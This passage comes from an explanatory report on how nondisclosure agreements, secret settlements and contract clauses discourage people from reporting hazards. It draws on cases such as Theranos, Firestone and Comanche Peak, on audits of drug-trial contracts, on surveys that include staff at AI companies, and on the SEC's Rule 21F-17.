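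*Compare the Efficacy and Safety of Deferoxamine, Deferasirox, and Deferiprone*, which pooled trials with 1,076 participants, found no significant difference between the three drugs in ferritin, a blood marker of iron. CAUT's committee considered ferritin a rough and sometimes misleading measure, but the analysis also ranked deferiprone first on liver iron. This is evidence that deferiprone works well on average, though it does not rule out a loss of effect in some patients. Even if Olivieri overestimated the danger, her patients needed to hear about it to decide whether to stay in the trial. The committee thought a doctor needs only a reasonable basis for believing in a risk, not proof.

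### Theranos

Theranos, a Silicon Valley company, claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. It began testing customers in Walgreens pharmacies in 2013, and some of its results were unreliable enough to mislead patients and their doctors. Its employees had signed confidentiality agreements.

Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, two laboratory workers at Theranos, raised concerns inside the company and left in 2014. Both later spoke to John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal*. In 2015 the company's lawyers threatened to sue them over the disclosure of confidential information, and Shultz's parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defence. In September Cheung wrote to the federal agency that regulates laboratories, and Carreyrou's first article appeared in October, about two years after the tests had gone on sale in pharmacies. Federal inspectors found problems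 that put patients in immediate jeopardy, and in 2016 Theranos voided two years of results from its own machines. In 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges concerning patients.

Theranos's lawyers could easily threaten to enforce the agreements, but they could probably have made similar threats under trade secret law. Disbelief was also an obstacle. Shultz's grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, sat on the company's board and at first believed Holmes over him. Congress created the federal trade secret immunity in 2016, too late for Shultz or Cheung. It would probably have covered Cheung's letter to the regulator, but not the conversations with a reporter that did much to expose the company.

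### Secret settlements over products

Injured customers often know less about a hazard than employees do, but their lawyers may learn a lot about it during a lawsuit. In the 1990s drivers and bereaved families sued the tyre maker Firestone after treads peeled off its tyres, often on Ford Explorers that then rolled over. Firestone settled many of the claims confidentially, which made it harder for one family's lawyer to learn what another had found. A Houston television station reported the pattern in February 2000, and in August Firestone recalled about 6.5 million tyres. Federal regulators eventually received reports of more than 200 deaths in the United States.

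Confidential settlements were only part of the reason for the delay. Keith Bradsher reported in *The New York Times* in 2001 that a group of plaintiffs' lawyers and a safety consultant had noticed the pattern by 1996 but had not told federal regulators. They feared that an inconclusive investigation would weaken their clients' lawsuits. By Bradsher's count, 190 people died over the next four years. No contract required the lawyers' silence, so a law against secret settlements would not have ended it. Congress responded to the scandal in 2000 with a law that requires manufacturers to report injury claims to the regulator, regardless of a settlement's terms.

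Confidentiality can matter more when victims hold most of the evidence. *Shedding Light on Secret Settlements*, by Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, quotes a Boston lawyer who had accepted secrecy in a settlement with an abusive priest. He said that, as a result, "further harm was done to children".

Texas and Florida had tried to limit this kind of secrecy in 1990, a decade before the tyre recall. Rule 76a of the Texas Rules of Civil Procedure requires judges to presume that court records are open. Anyone who wants to seal them must show a serious interest that clearly outweighs both that presumption and any probable harm to public health or safety. The rule also covers some documents never filed with the court, including settlement agreements that restrict information about a probable danger to the public, though the parties can still keep the amount paid secret.

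Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act forbids judges from issuing orders that conceal a "public hazard", which includes any product, procedure or person that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. It also voids any part of a private contract that conceals such a hazard or information people could use to protect themselves from it. Trade secrets unrelated to the hazard stay protected. Unlike most whistleblower laws, the act applies even if nobody has broken a law. An engineer who knew that scooter batteries had burned people and would burn more could rely on it even if no safety rule covered the product.

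Neither state's reform prevented the Firestone deaths, many of which happened in hot states such as Texas and Florida. One weakness is that both parties to a settlement usually want it to go through, so neither has much reason to tell a judge that the agreement hides a danger. Florida lets journalists and other affected people challenge a secret agreement, but they first have to find out that it exists.

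### Comanche Peak

Joseph Macktal's settlement is the clearest example of a company paying for silence about safety. He was an electrician for Brown & Root, the contractor building the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas. According to the Fifth Circuit's *Macktal v. Secretary of Labor* (1991), he visited the company's in-house safety programme six times between October 1985 and January 1986. After receiving a report about his absences, he wrote that managers were harassing him for revealing safety problems, and asked to stop work until federal agencies had resolved the matter. Brown & Root treated this as a resignation and escorted him off the site.

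Macktal filed a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department and settled it for $35,000, of which his lawyers took $20,000. He later said his lawyers had coerced him into the deal. In paragraph 3 of the settlement, he promised not to testify voluntarily in any proceeding about the plant's safety and to take reasonable steps to resist a subpoena. His lawyers promised not to call him as a witness. In a sworn statement, Macktal listed problems he believed endangered the public or broke federal rules, but the later rulings on his settlement did not decide whether he was right.

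The clause kept his testimony from the licensing board of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and from a citizens' group taking part in its hearings. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workers Paid Not to Testify* (1989) reported that the agreement became known only after the board had ended those hearings. In December 1988 the NRC said it saw no violation of federal law or its own regulations, according to The Washington Post's *NRC Did Not Object to Contractor Buying Whistle-Blower's Silence* (1989). By then a Senate subcommittee was investigating and had found a second such deal at the same plant. In April 1989 the NRC reversed itself and ordered nuclear companies to tell employees to disregard any such restriction.

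The Labor Department took longer to resolve the matter. In 1989 the Secretary of Labor struck out paragraph 3 and approved the rest of the settlement, which would have ended Macktal's complaint. The Fifth Circuit ruled in 1991 that the Secretary had to accept or reject a settlement as a whole. In the U.S. Department of Labor's *Macktal v. Brown & Root* (1993), a new Secretary, Robert Reich, rejected it. Brown & Root argued that the clause no longer mattered, because Macktal had already told government agencies everything he knew and the company had promised not to enforce it over contact with the NRC. Reich replied that this promise might not cover other agencies, and that approving the settlement could make other whistleblowers think such clauses were legitimate.

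The all-or-nothing approach gives employers a stronger reason to leave such clauses out. If officials only strike an illegal clause, an employer loses nothing by including it, and the clause may keep the worker quiet until someone objects. If the clause can invalidate the whole settlement, the employer also risks losing the release from the worker's claims that it paid for.

It is less clear whether the contract kept Macktal quiet. Brown & Root pointed out that he could have gone to the NRC before signing. According to an NRC order, Macktal said he had withheld some safety information from its staff in March 1986, months before the settlement, so something other than paragraph 3 must have held him back then. That clause did add a restriction, though, by committing him to resist even a subpoena.

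In 1990 the NRC made its directive a permanent rule, 10 CFR 50.7(f), in the section *Employee protection*. Under the rule, no agreement affecting the terms of employment, including a settlement of an employee's complaint to the Labor Department, may "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" an employee from taking part in protected activity. The word "discourage" can cover clauses that permit a report but leave the employee worse off for making one. Protected activity includes telling the NRC or the employer about possible violations "or other matters within NRC's regulatory responsibilities", so an engineer at a nuclear plant can report a danger without first working out whether it breaks a rule.

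The rule expressly protects reports to the NRC and the employer, but it does not mention warnings to a newspaper or to engineers at another plant. Macktal worked for a contractor, and the NRC did not clarify until 2007 that it could fine contractors that retaliate against employees for protected activity (NRC, 2007).

Old agreements can also outlast a change in the rules. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's Use of Anti-gag Clauses* found that this federal safety board, which is subject to a separate law on government NDAs, had issued incomplete and inconsistent NDAs between 2012 and 2019. The board tried to explain their rights to two people whose agreements lacked the required whistleblower language. It reached one by email, but the other had left the agency and could not be reached despite several attempts.

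## Audits of contracts in medicine

In an audit, researchers collect a batch of contracts without knowing whether any were used to hide something, and count how many contain particular terms. A case history starts instead from a hazard that became public. Audits are easier in medicine than in most industries because ethics committees keep the plans of drug trials, public hospitals have to release many of their contracts on request, and at least one university system has opened its settlement files.

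### Who controls a trial's results

An ethics committee has to approve a drug trial's protocol, the document that sets out how the trial will run, before the trial can begin. Protocols often describe the sponsor's deal with the doctors running the trial, including who may publish the results. Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues read 44 Danish protocols from 1994 and 1995 for company-initiated trials and reported their findings in *JAMA* in 2006 (also published in Danish as *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*). In 22 of the protocols, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, so it could have prevented publication. Another 18 had other constraints on publication. In 16 trials the sponsor could see the data as they came in, and in another 16 it could stop the trial at any time for any reason, the power Apotex used to end Olivieri's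 trials. The published reports mentioned none of this.

A Danish drug industry body publicly attacked the paper and accused its authors of scientific misconduct, as Gornall reported in the *BMJ*. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016), a much larger audit by a different team, later found a similar pattern in protocols that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of 647 protocols with some industry involvement, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication, and 393 of those gave the company a right to disapprove or at least review manuscripts.

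Of the 456 protocols that mentioned an agreement, 86% gave the company either a veto or a right to read the draft. The other 191 mentioned no agreement, so the share of all 647 protocols is 61%. Both figures combine the two rights because the wording was often too vague for the researchers to tell which one the company had.

Readers of medical journals seldom learn about these terms. Kasenda and colleagues compared the protocols and papers of 268 published trials, and 197 of the papers did not mention the agreement. Another 25 suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but for 18 of those 25, the protocol gave the company a right to review or disapprove the manuscript.

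The newest audit, *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, including Gøtzsche, 2021), used freedom-of-information requests to get documents for 42 Danish trials approved in late 2012 and early 2013. It sorted the constraints more finely than earlier audits had. The sponsor could review manuscripts in 30 trials and delay publication in 21, and investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments in 13. None of the consent documents for the 30 trials with constraints mentioned them to patients. The auditors had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the files, so they could not publish detailed examples.

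| Audit | Trials approved | Industry trials examined | With limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gøtzsche and colleagues, Denmark | 1994–95 | 44 | 40 (91%) |
| Kasenda and colleagues, three countries | 2000–03 | 547 | 383 (70%) |
| Gøtzsche and colleagues, Denmark | 2004 | 44 | 41 (93%) |
| Paludan-Müller and colleagues, Denmark | 2012–13 | 32 | 29 (91%) |

The table counts only trials that companies initiated or sponsored. The 70% is a minimum, since 130 of those protocols did not mention publication rights and another 20 referred to a separate document that the researchers could not see. In Denmark the share hardly changed in eighteen years. There seems to be no later audit, so it is hard to say what contracts for trials starting in 2026 contain.

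Mello, Clarridge and Studdert surveyed administrators at 107 American medical schools for a 2005 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. More than 85% said their office would not let a sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish the results. However, half would let the sponsor draft the manuscript, and 41% would accept a ban on sharing the data with third parties after the trial. The researchers could not examine actual contracts, according to California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research*, so the answers describe policy rather than practice. In the Synthroid case, the university signed a contract that let the sponsor veto publication, despite having a policy against such vetoes.

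A right to publish is also of little use without access to the data. In an earlier survey that Duke Health describes, the typical medical centre reported that only 1% of its agreements for multi-hospital studies guaranteed authors independent access to all the trial's data. A doctor who sees only the patients at one hospital may be free to publish but unable to notice a rare side effect.

### Clauses and missing results

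A contract that clearly gives a sponsor a veto does not show that the sponsor used it. Kasenda and colleagues checked which trials had been published in a journal by 2013. Of the 393 trials in which the company could review or disapprove manuscripts, 240 (61%) led to a full article, compared with 28 of the 39 trials (72%) with no constraints. Critics of these clauses would expect such a gap, but with only 39 unconstrained trials it could easily be due to chance. Most of those 39 were also run by academics, so they probably differed from the others in more than their contracts. Across the whole sample, company-sponsored and investigator-sponsored trials were published at the same rate, 60%. Many trials evidently go unpublished without a company forbidding it, perhaps because recruitment failed or the researchers moved on.

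Publication is a crude test because a sponsor that can insist on changes may tone down a paper's account of side effects before letting it through, and the trial still counts as published. To detect suppression, researchers would need to know whether trials with bad results go unpublished more often when the sponsor has a veto. These audits counted clauses and articles but did not compare the trials' results.

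### Malpractice settlements

Patients injured by a doctor may know about a danger to the next patient, and a settlement can stop them from describing it. For a 2015 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Sage and colleagues audited malpractice settlements at the University of Texas System, which insures its own 6,000 doctors. Of 124 settlements, 110 (88.7%) had nondisclosure terms, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice nondisclosure terms can vary*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Details of most medical malpractice settlements hidden from public view* reports that all 110 prohibited disclosing the terms and the amount, and 55.5% also prohibited disclosing that there had been a settlement.

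Hiding the settlement amount probably does future patients little harm, but other terms in the same agreements were more serious. Nearly half of the agreements barred disclosure of the facts of the claim, and about a quarter barred reports to regulatory agencies, which could include the state board that licenses the doctor. The university has since stopped barring reports to regulators, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Use of nondisclosure agreements in medical malpractice settlements*, a summary from the federal agency for healthcare quality. This suggests the university did not need that term to settle cases. These figures come from one public university that let outsiders see its files, and private insurers' agreements may be stricter or looser.

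Regulators can also learn about settlements from the National Practitioner Data Bank. Federal law requires anyone who pays a malpractice claim on behalf of an individual doctor to report the payment there, regardless of the settlement's terms. Hospitals and licensing boards can search the data bank by a doctor's name, but patients cannot. A payment made only on behalf of a hospital does not have to be reported.

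### Software that hospitals could not criticise

Hospitals can also give up their own right to speak by contract. Most American hospitals keep patients' charts in electronic health records, and flaws in the software's design can injure patients. For example, an ordering screen may fill in a default dose without the doctor noticing. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, warned that vendors' contracts were limiting what anyone could learn about these dangers.

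In 2015 Politico used public records requests to obtain 11 contracts covering six large software vendors, including Epic and Cerner. According to Healthcare Dive, 10 of them blocked healthcare providers from revealing problems with the software. MedCity News adds that the contracts came from only three states. The sample is small, and WBUR (2019) reported that there was still no official count.

Vendors argued that screenshots of their software were intellectual property. Some restrictions were themselves confidential. *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination* (2018) cites the head of medical software at a large hospital whose vendor would not let it share the document setting out the vendor's limits on publishing screenshots.

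Congress responded in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The detailed rule dates from 2020 and appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 170.403 Communications*. It applies to companies whose health software has federal certification, and it protects communication about six subjects:

- how usable the software is
- how well it exchanges data with other systems
- its security
- users' experiences with it
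- developers' business practices in exchanging health records
- how people have used it

Some reports on these subjects are unconditionally protected, even if they contain trade secrets. A vendor may not stop anyone from telling government agencies, accreditation bodies or patient safety organisations about "adverse events, hazards, and other unsafe conditions". (Patient safety organisations collect error reports from many hospitals and look for patterns.) The same protection covers disclosures that the law requires, and reports to the government about cyberattacks, unlawful practices or breaches of the certification rules.

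For everything else on the six subjects, the vendor may impose only the restrictions that the rule lists. It may silence its own employees and contractors, protect parts of the software that users never see, and guard its intellectual property no more broadly than necessary. It may also require people to share only as many screenshots as they need and not to alter them, apart from resizing or adding notes. Suppose that a nurse notices that a dose field keeps resetting to the adult amount:

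| Speaker and audience | Can the vendor forbid it? |
|---|---|
| The nurse tells a patient safety organisation and attaches a confidential manual | No |
| The nurse shows a conference some screenshots | No, but it can limit their number and forbid alterations |
| The vendor's own engineer tells a government agency | No |
| The vendor's own engineer tells a newspaper | Yes |
| A hospital testing an unreleased version tells other hospitals | Yes, until release |

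Like the nuclear industry's rule, this one covers hazards even when no one has broken a law. Unlike most whistleblower laws, it also covers disclosures to organisations that can warn other hospitals, not only to regulators. But it binds only software developers, so a hospital that buys the software could still have its own policy against staff talking to the press.

The rule also covers old contracts. Vendors may not enforce a forbidden clause, must delete it when they next renew or modify the contract, and until then must tell affected customers in writing every year that it has no force. In principle, these notices should reduce the chilling effect of void clauses, because customers hear from the company itself that it will not sue.

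### Did the software rule change anything?

Bapna, Miller and Ratwani (2023), in *Electronic health record "gag clauses" and the prevalence of screenshots*, looked for an effect in medical journal articles about the usability and safety of health records. Six of the 79 articles from 2015 to 2019 (7.6%) included a screenshot of a problem, as did three of the 40 from 2020 to early 2023 (7.5%). The share of articles that would have benefited from a screenshot but lacked one rose from 10% to 20%.

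The American Medical Association's *Can physicians openly discuss EHR issues?* (2025) uses this study to argue that doctors and journal editors need to hear more about their rights. That may be true, but three articles are weak evidence for it. With a sample of 40, the true share after the rule could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%, so the study could have missed a doubling. Some of the later articles may also have been submitted to journals before the rule took effect. Screenshots in journals also don't measure reports to agencies and safety organisations, which the rule protects most strongly.

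Bapna and colleagues suggest that hospitals may still hold back criticism because they rely on their vendor for fixes and upgrades. A ban on gag clauses does not address this, since a vendor needs no contract to be slow in helping a customer that has criticized it.

The rule was still in force in August 2026. In October the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, published a large deregulatory rule, HTI-5, most of which takes effect in late December. It cuts 14 certification criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The sections on developers' duties in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) cover five conditions of certification, but not the one on communications.

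HTI-5 does remove a different safeguard. From January 2025, vendors of certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, including its known risks. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that HTI-5 ends this requirement, so vendors no longer have to disclose the risks they know about, although hospital staff keep the right to discuss any they discover.

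### Making sponsors publish

For drug trials, lawmakers instead made disclosure a duty. Sponsors enter each trial in a public registry around the time it starts, list the outcomes they plan to measure, and later post the results there. If the results never appear, anyone can see that they are missing without a researcher having to break a contract. Psychiatric News (2005) described an early version, in which journals and drug companies agreed to register all drug trials beyond phase 1, the first small tests in people.

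In 2007, Congress required most later-stage trials of drugs and devices to be registered. Sponsors must register on ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must generally post summary results within a year of collecting the main data, but can ask for more time if the product is not yet approved. Sponsors who break these rules can be fined more than $10,000 a day.

Compliance was poor at first. In a 2015 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Anderson and colleagues examined 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 and probably fell under the law. Only 13% had reported results within a year, and 38% had done so by September 2013. After stricter regulations took effect in 2017, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked 4,209 trials for a 2020 paper in *The Lancet*. Of these, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The government had not yet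 fined anyone.

Companies did better than universities at meeting the deadline. The difference was larger in Europe, where Goldacre and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2018 that sponsors had posted the results due for 68% of commercial trials and 11% of non-commercial ones. Researchers whom no company had silenced therefore account for much of the missing evidence, and better contracts would not have produced it.

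Registries are also slow. Results posted a year after a trial ends would have come too late for Olivieri's patients, who needed a warning while they were still taking the drug. American sponsors have a separate duty to tell the FDA within 15 days when they conclude that a serious and unexpected reaction may be due to the drug. But the sponsor decides whether the drug may be responsible, and Apotex disagreed with Olivieri about that.

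## Surveys and experiments on what people think they may say

A clause can only keep people quiet if they think it might be used against them, which audits that count clauses do not measure. Nancy Olivieri delayed her warnings about deferiprone partly because of a contract that, according to the later inquiry, did not cover her findings. The best measurements of how often people react this way come from a different kind of term, the noncompete clause, which bars workers from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. Some American states, such as California, refuse to enforce noncompetes, so researchers can compare workers who signed the same clause in states where it is enforceable and states where it is not.

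### Noncompetes that no court would enforce

In nationally representative data on about 11,500 people in the American labour force, workers with noncompetes changed jobs less often, and their moves tended more towards firms that did not compete with their employer. Both patterns appeared even in states that do not enforce noncompetes, which suggests that some workers do not know the law. Workers with noncompetes seemed to search for jobs as much as other workers and to attract as many offers. But they often gave the clause as an important reason for turning down an offer from a competitor, even where it was void.

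Prescott and Starr (2022), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, used the same survey to study what workers thought the law was. About 70% of those with an unenforceable noncompete believed it was enforceable. Workers who believed this also thought their employer was more likely to sue them, and the belief probably led some to pass up better jobs.

Prescott and Starr then told workers in an experiment whether their noncompetes were enforceable. The information changed workers' beliefs and what they said they would do, but an unenforceable noncompete remained a factor in whether they would take a new job.

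This can be sensible, because an employer can sue over a void clause, and the worker has to pay a lawyer even to win. The scooter engineer from earlier sections valued warning people at $5,000 and faced a 10% chance of a $100,000 lawsuit. If $60,000 of that is damages and $40,000 is legal fees, an engineer who learns that the clause is void can disregard the damages but still faces an expected cost of $4,000 in fees. That is low enough for the engineer to speak. If the company could also withhold $40,000 of severance, the engineer would stay silent despite knowing the law.

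The survey data are limited because employers choose who gets a noncompete and may choose people who would have stayed anyway. Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr avoided this problem in *Clause and Effect* by assigning the clause at random. Working with two finance firms, they made about 14,000 offers of short-term work to freelance recruiters. The first firm's contract included its usual noncompete, a more prominent version or none. The recruiters screened résumés, which gave them access to confidential material about candidates and pay.

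Removing the noncompete increased moves between the two competing firms by 30–57% and raised workers' total earnings from those firms by 12–16%. Cowgill and colleagues found no sign that removing it led to leaks of confidential information, and their data could rule out even small effects. They also found no evidence that workers had accepted noncompetes in return for higher pay.

This experiment varied whether a contract had a noncompete, not whether a court would enforce it, so it does not directly test void clauses. However, many of the recruiters seemed unaware of their noncompete until the firm contacted them after the job had ended, which suggests that a clause may start to matter only when the firm brings it up. If NDAs work the same way, a letter reminding a departing engineer of an NDA could do more to silence them than signing it did.

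### Do the results carry over to NDAs?

All of this evidence concerns people changing jobs, and none of it measures whether they disclosed a hazard. It applies to NDAs only if signers misjudge their NDAs about as badly as workers misjudge noncompetes, and if the resulting fear deters them from speaking as much as it deters workers from taking a better job.

The first condition seems likely to hold. A noncompete is often void under a state's law, which is easy to explain to a worker. An NDA is usually valid for trade secrets and unenforceable only against certain disclosures to certain people. A worker who wants to know whether it covers a battery test has to understand both the contract and its exceptions, which even judges have disagreed about.

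The second condition is harder to assess. Workers who obey a void noncompete give up higher pay, so their fear of the clause must outweigh that gain. People who warn others about a hazard seldom gain anything except a clear conscience, so a weaker fear could be enough to stop them. But an employee can send a document to a journalist or regulator anonymously, while it is hard to work for a competitor in secret. The noncompete results therefore probably understate the effect of NDAs on people who would have to give their names, but may overstate the effect on anonymous leaks.

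### People who have signed NDAs

Direct evidence on NDAs comes mostly from interviews about harassment and discrimination. For the Clayman Institute's *Assessing the impact of non-disclosure agreements and forced arbitration clauses* (2024), Chan, Nichols and colleagues at Stanford interviewed 23 people who had signed NDAs at work. Many had not realised when they were hired how much the NDA would affect their legal rights. Vague, broad wording left employees unsure what they were allowed to say, and according to the Clayman Institute, companies used that uncertainty to press people into settlements. One participant had wanted to speak out but "was reminded" of the NDA.

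deHaan and colleagues cite this work, which they call a survey, for the reasons employees comply: the risk of a lawsuit, the loss of severance, damage to their reputation and difficulty finding work. A law that voids the clause should reduce the first two but does much less about the others.

Readers cannot infer from the 23 participants how common these experiences are. The researchers recruited through community organisations, professional networks, flyers and the advocacy group Lift Our Voices. People whom an NDA had hurt were more likely to hear about the project and want to take part, while those who had ignored one without consequences had less reason to come forward.

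Under a 2019 New Jersey law, contract terms that conceal the details of discrimination, retaliation or harassment claims cannot be enforced against employees. For *Breaking the Silence*, Gough interviewed 28 people in the state, chosen for their experience of such disputes or of the law. Seven of eight workers who had experienced harassment or discrimination had never heard of the law or learned of it only after hiring a lawyer. Only one of the six business owners and human resources officers knew about it before Gough contacted them. All 12 lawyers knew it well.

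Some employers' lawyers had started recommending nondisparagement clauses in place of NDAs. One conceded that such a clause might not hold up in court, but said "it is an extraordinary plaintiff who is going to risk a settlement". This is good evidence that at least some lawyers draft contracts expecting void clauses to deter signers. It also fits the argument in *Deterring Unenforceable Terms*, a law review article, that most signers take such terms at face value. A company can therefore benefit from a term even if a judge would strike it out, as the Secretary of Labor first did in Macktal's case.

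Two of the workers Gough interviewed had settled before the law took effect. Both said that without an NDA they would have spoken out during their lawsuits, but no longer wanted to revisit that time even if they were free to. This suggests that releasing people from old NDAs may reveal less about hazards than an earlier ban on such agreements would have.

### General and specific carve-outs

The obvious remedy for misunderstanding is to state in the contract what the signer may do. Suppose that the scooter company adds one of these two invented sentences to its separation agreement:

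> Nothing in this agreement limits any right you have under the law.

> You may report a safety concern about our products to the Consumer Product Safety Commission at any time, without telling us and without losing your severance.

The first sentence is a general savings clause, which a court might read as permitting everything the second permits. But it helps only engineers who already know that the law lets them report a fire hazard, and the evidence from noncompetes and from New Jersey suggests that many people do not know their rights. The second sentence names the agency and addresses two likely worries, that engineers must tell the company and that they will lose their severance. The SEC has also pushed companies towards explicit wording.

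Prescott and Starr's experiment gives a rough idea of how much a savings clause could achieve. They told workers how the law treated their contracts, which is much more than a savings clause tells them, and the void clause still affected workers' plans. A general savings clause would probably do less than this information did. A specific carve-out might do more, because it is a promise from the employer. Workers who hear from a researcher that a clause is void may still expect to be sued, but an employer that has agreed in writing to allow a report would find it awkward to sue over it.

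If a contract names one agency, however, a reader may conclude that it forbids contacting anyone else, including the local fire department or an engineer at another firm that uses the same cells. Adding a general sentence after the specific one could reduce this problem, but the reader would still have to work out what other rights exist.

These are inferences, since none of the studies described here compared the two kinds of carve-out. Experiments on contract wording are fairly new. *Contract Consideration and Behavior* (2017) reports what Hoffman and Eigen believed were the first tests of how people respond to formal statements that a contract binds them, or to disclaimers that it does not. Carve-outs are more complicated than either, because they leave part of the promise in force. Researchers could usefully give employees the same NDA with different carve-outs, describe several hazards,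 and ask whom they could tell about each. The experiment would be cheap, and companies could run it on their own contracts.

### Staff at AI companies

Researchers have only begun to ask such questions at frontier AI developers. The main source is the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders who want to raise concerns. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors for *AI Companies*, its call for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. It reports that a large share of them did not know about or did not understand their company's internal reporting system.

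Others distrusted their companies' whistleblowing procedures or were afraid to ask about them. One respondent to an anonymous AIWI survey wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers were automatically told when someone had taken training on internal whistleblowing.

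Outsiders cannot easily tell whether these employees misunderstood good policies or correctly distrusted bad ones. AIWI (2025) said in July that OpenAI was the only frontier company to have published its policy, which it did after the controversy over its nondisparagement clauses. The Information reported that an unnamed company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, an opinion article about a California law, Ganz and Koch report that every respondent to AIWI's survey of frontier lab employees was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Koch founded AIWI. The article does not give the number of respondents or explain how AIWI recruited them. If AIWI had picked five employees at random, a unanimous answer would be compatible with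 only about half of all employees feeling this way. With 50, the true share would probably be above 90%. The respondents were probably not a random sample, since people who worry about reporting are more likely to answer a whistleblowing group's survey.

The result still deserves attention because it points to a barrier that contracts do not create. A carve-out that allows employees to report to a regulator is of little use to those who think the regulator would not understand the report.

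AIWI has since designed a more careful anonymous survey with Coventry University. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up and the channels people would use. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. To keep out impostors, AIWI recruits through entry points it can partly verify, asks trivia that only insiders should know, and removes contradictory responses.

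More thorough screening to confirm that respondents work at an AI lab gives nervous employees more reason to avoid a survey. Those who have signed the strictest contracts or know of the most serious hazards may be the least willing to answer.

### From intentions to disclosures

People's honest answers about whether they would report a danger are a poor guide to what they will do. In a 2012 experiment, the psychologists Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange asked 138 students what they would do if a researcher wanted help recruiting people for a harmful study. About 65% said they would report the researcher to a university committee. When the psychologists put 149 other students in that situation, about 9% did so, although none of them was bound by an NDA or risked losing a job.

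Stated intentions are more useful for comparing groups. If researchers randomly give two groups different contracts, and both groups exaggerate their courage equally, the difference between their answers still shows which contract discourages people more. The information experiment in Prescott and Starr (2024), the published version of the noncompete paper, relies on this kind of comparison. But the difference in actual behavior may be much smaller. If most people who say they would speak would stay silent under either contract, a clearer carve-out could lead many more people to say they would speak but produce few extra reports.

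Studies of people who spoke out omit everyone who kept quiet. Beri and Baker (2026) examined about 30 whistleblower cases and were surprised by how often moral motives played a part, usually alongside others. Four of the whistleblowers, three of them employees of private companies, received death threats. These people may have been unusually willing to accept risks, so the clauses that failed to stop them could still stop their colleagues.

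AIWI has documented six people in AI who put their names to disclosures and another sixteen cases in which insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists, all in about a year. Anonymity lowers the chance of a lawsuit whatever the contract says, which may be why so many chose it. But it also makes a warning harder for outsiders to check, and harder for the insider to follow up when a company denies it.

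## The SEC's record of enforcing Rule 21F-17

A clause can keep people quiet even when it is void, so a court's refusal to enforce it is a weak remedy. Since 2015 the SEC has gone further and fined companies for using such clauses, usually without any sign that a clause had stopped anyone from reporting.

### What the rule forbids

The Dodd-Frank Act set up the SEC's whistleblower programme but did not expressly forbid companies to discourage reports. The SEC added that ban in Rule 21F-17(a), which took effect in August 2011. The rule begins, "No person may take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. It gives enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement as an example of impeding, with an exception for some agreements that protect what lawyers know about their clients.

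The rule's words "no person" apply to far more than listed companies and their staff. Ceresney, June and Riewe note in *Settled Actions Reiterate SEC’s Broad Interpretation of Rule 21F-17(a) Whistleblower Impediments* that the SEC has applied the rule to private companies and to agreements with consultants and customers. This is why whistleblowers could ask the SEC in 2024 to investigate OpenAI's agreements.

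Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about possible violations of securities law. If a scooter company hid battery fires from its investors, an engineer there could tell the SEC, but the rule would not protect an engineer who warned scooter owners. Employees cannot sue under the rule, because only the SEC enforces it.

Pacella (2018), in *Silencing Whistleblowers by Contract*, notes that the rule also does not say whether employers may stop staff from giving the SEC confidential documents that support a report. Erhart and Pircio, discussed above, both faced lawsuits over documents they had taken.

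Direct access to the SEC became more important in 2018, when the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. Someone who has told only a manager has to rely on other laws.

### One clause taken apart

The SEC first used the rule against a contract in April 2015, when it fined KBR, an engineering contractor in Houston. When employees complained of illegal or unethical conduct, KBR's investigators interviewed witnesses, often including the person who had complained, and had them sign a confidentiality statement at the start. The SEC's *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015) gives both the original wording and KBR's replacement.

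| Original wording | Why it failed | Corrected wording |
|---|---|---|
| "I am prohibited from discussing any particulars regarding this interview" | The ban covers everyone, so it covers the SEC | "Nothing in this Confidentiality Statement prohibits me from reporting possible violations of federal law" |
| "without the prior authorization of the Law Department" | The company learns of the report in advance and can refuse permission | "I do not need the prior authorization of the Law Department" and "I am not required to notify the company" |
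| Disclosure "may be grounds for disciplinary action up to and including termination of employment" | The witness could lose a job for reporting | No new sentence, but the threat no longer applies to reports to the government |

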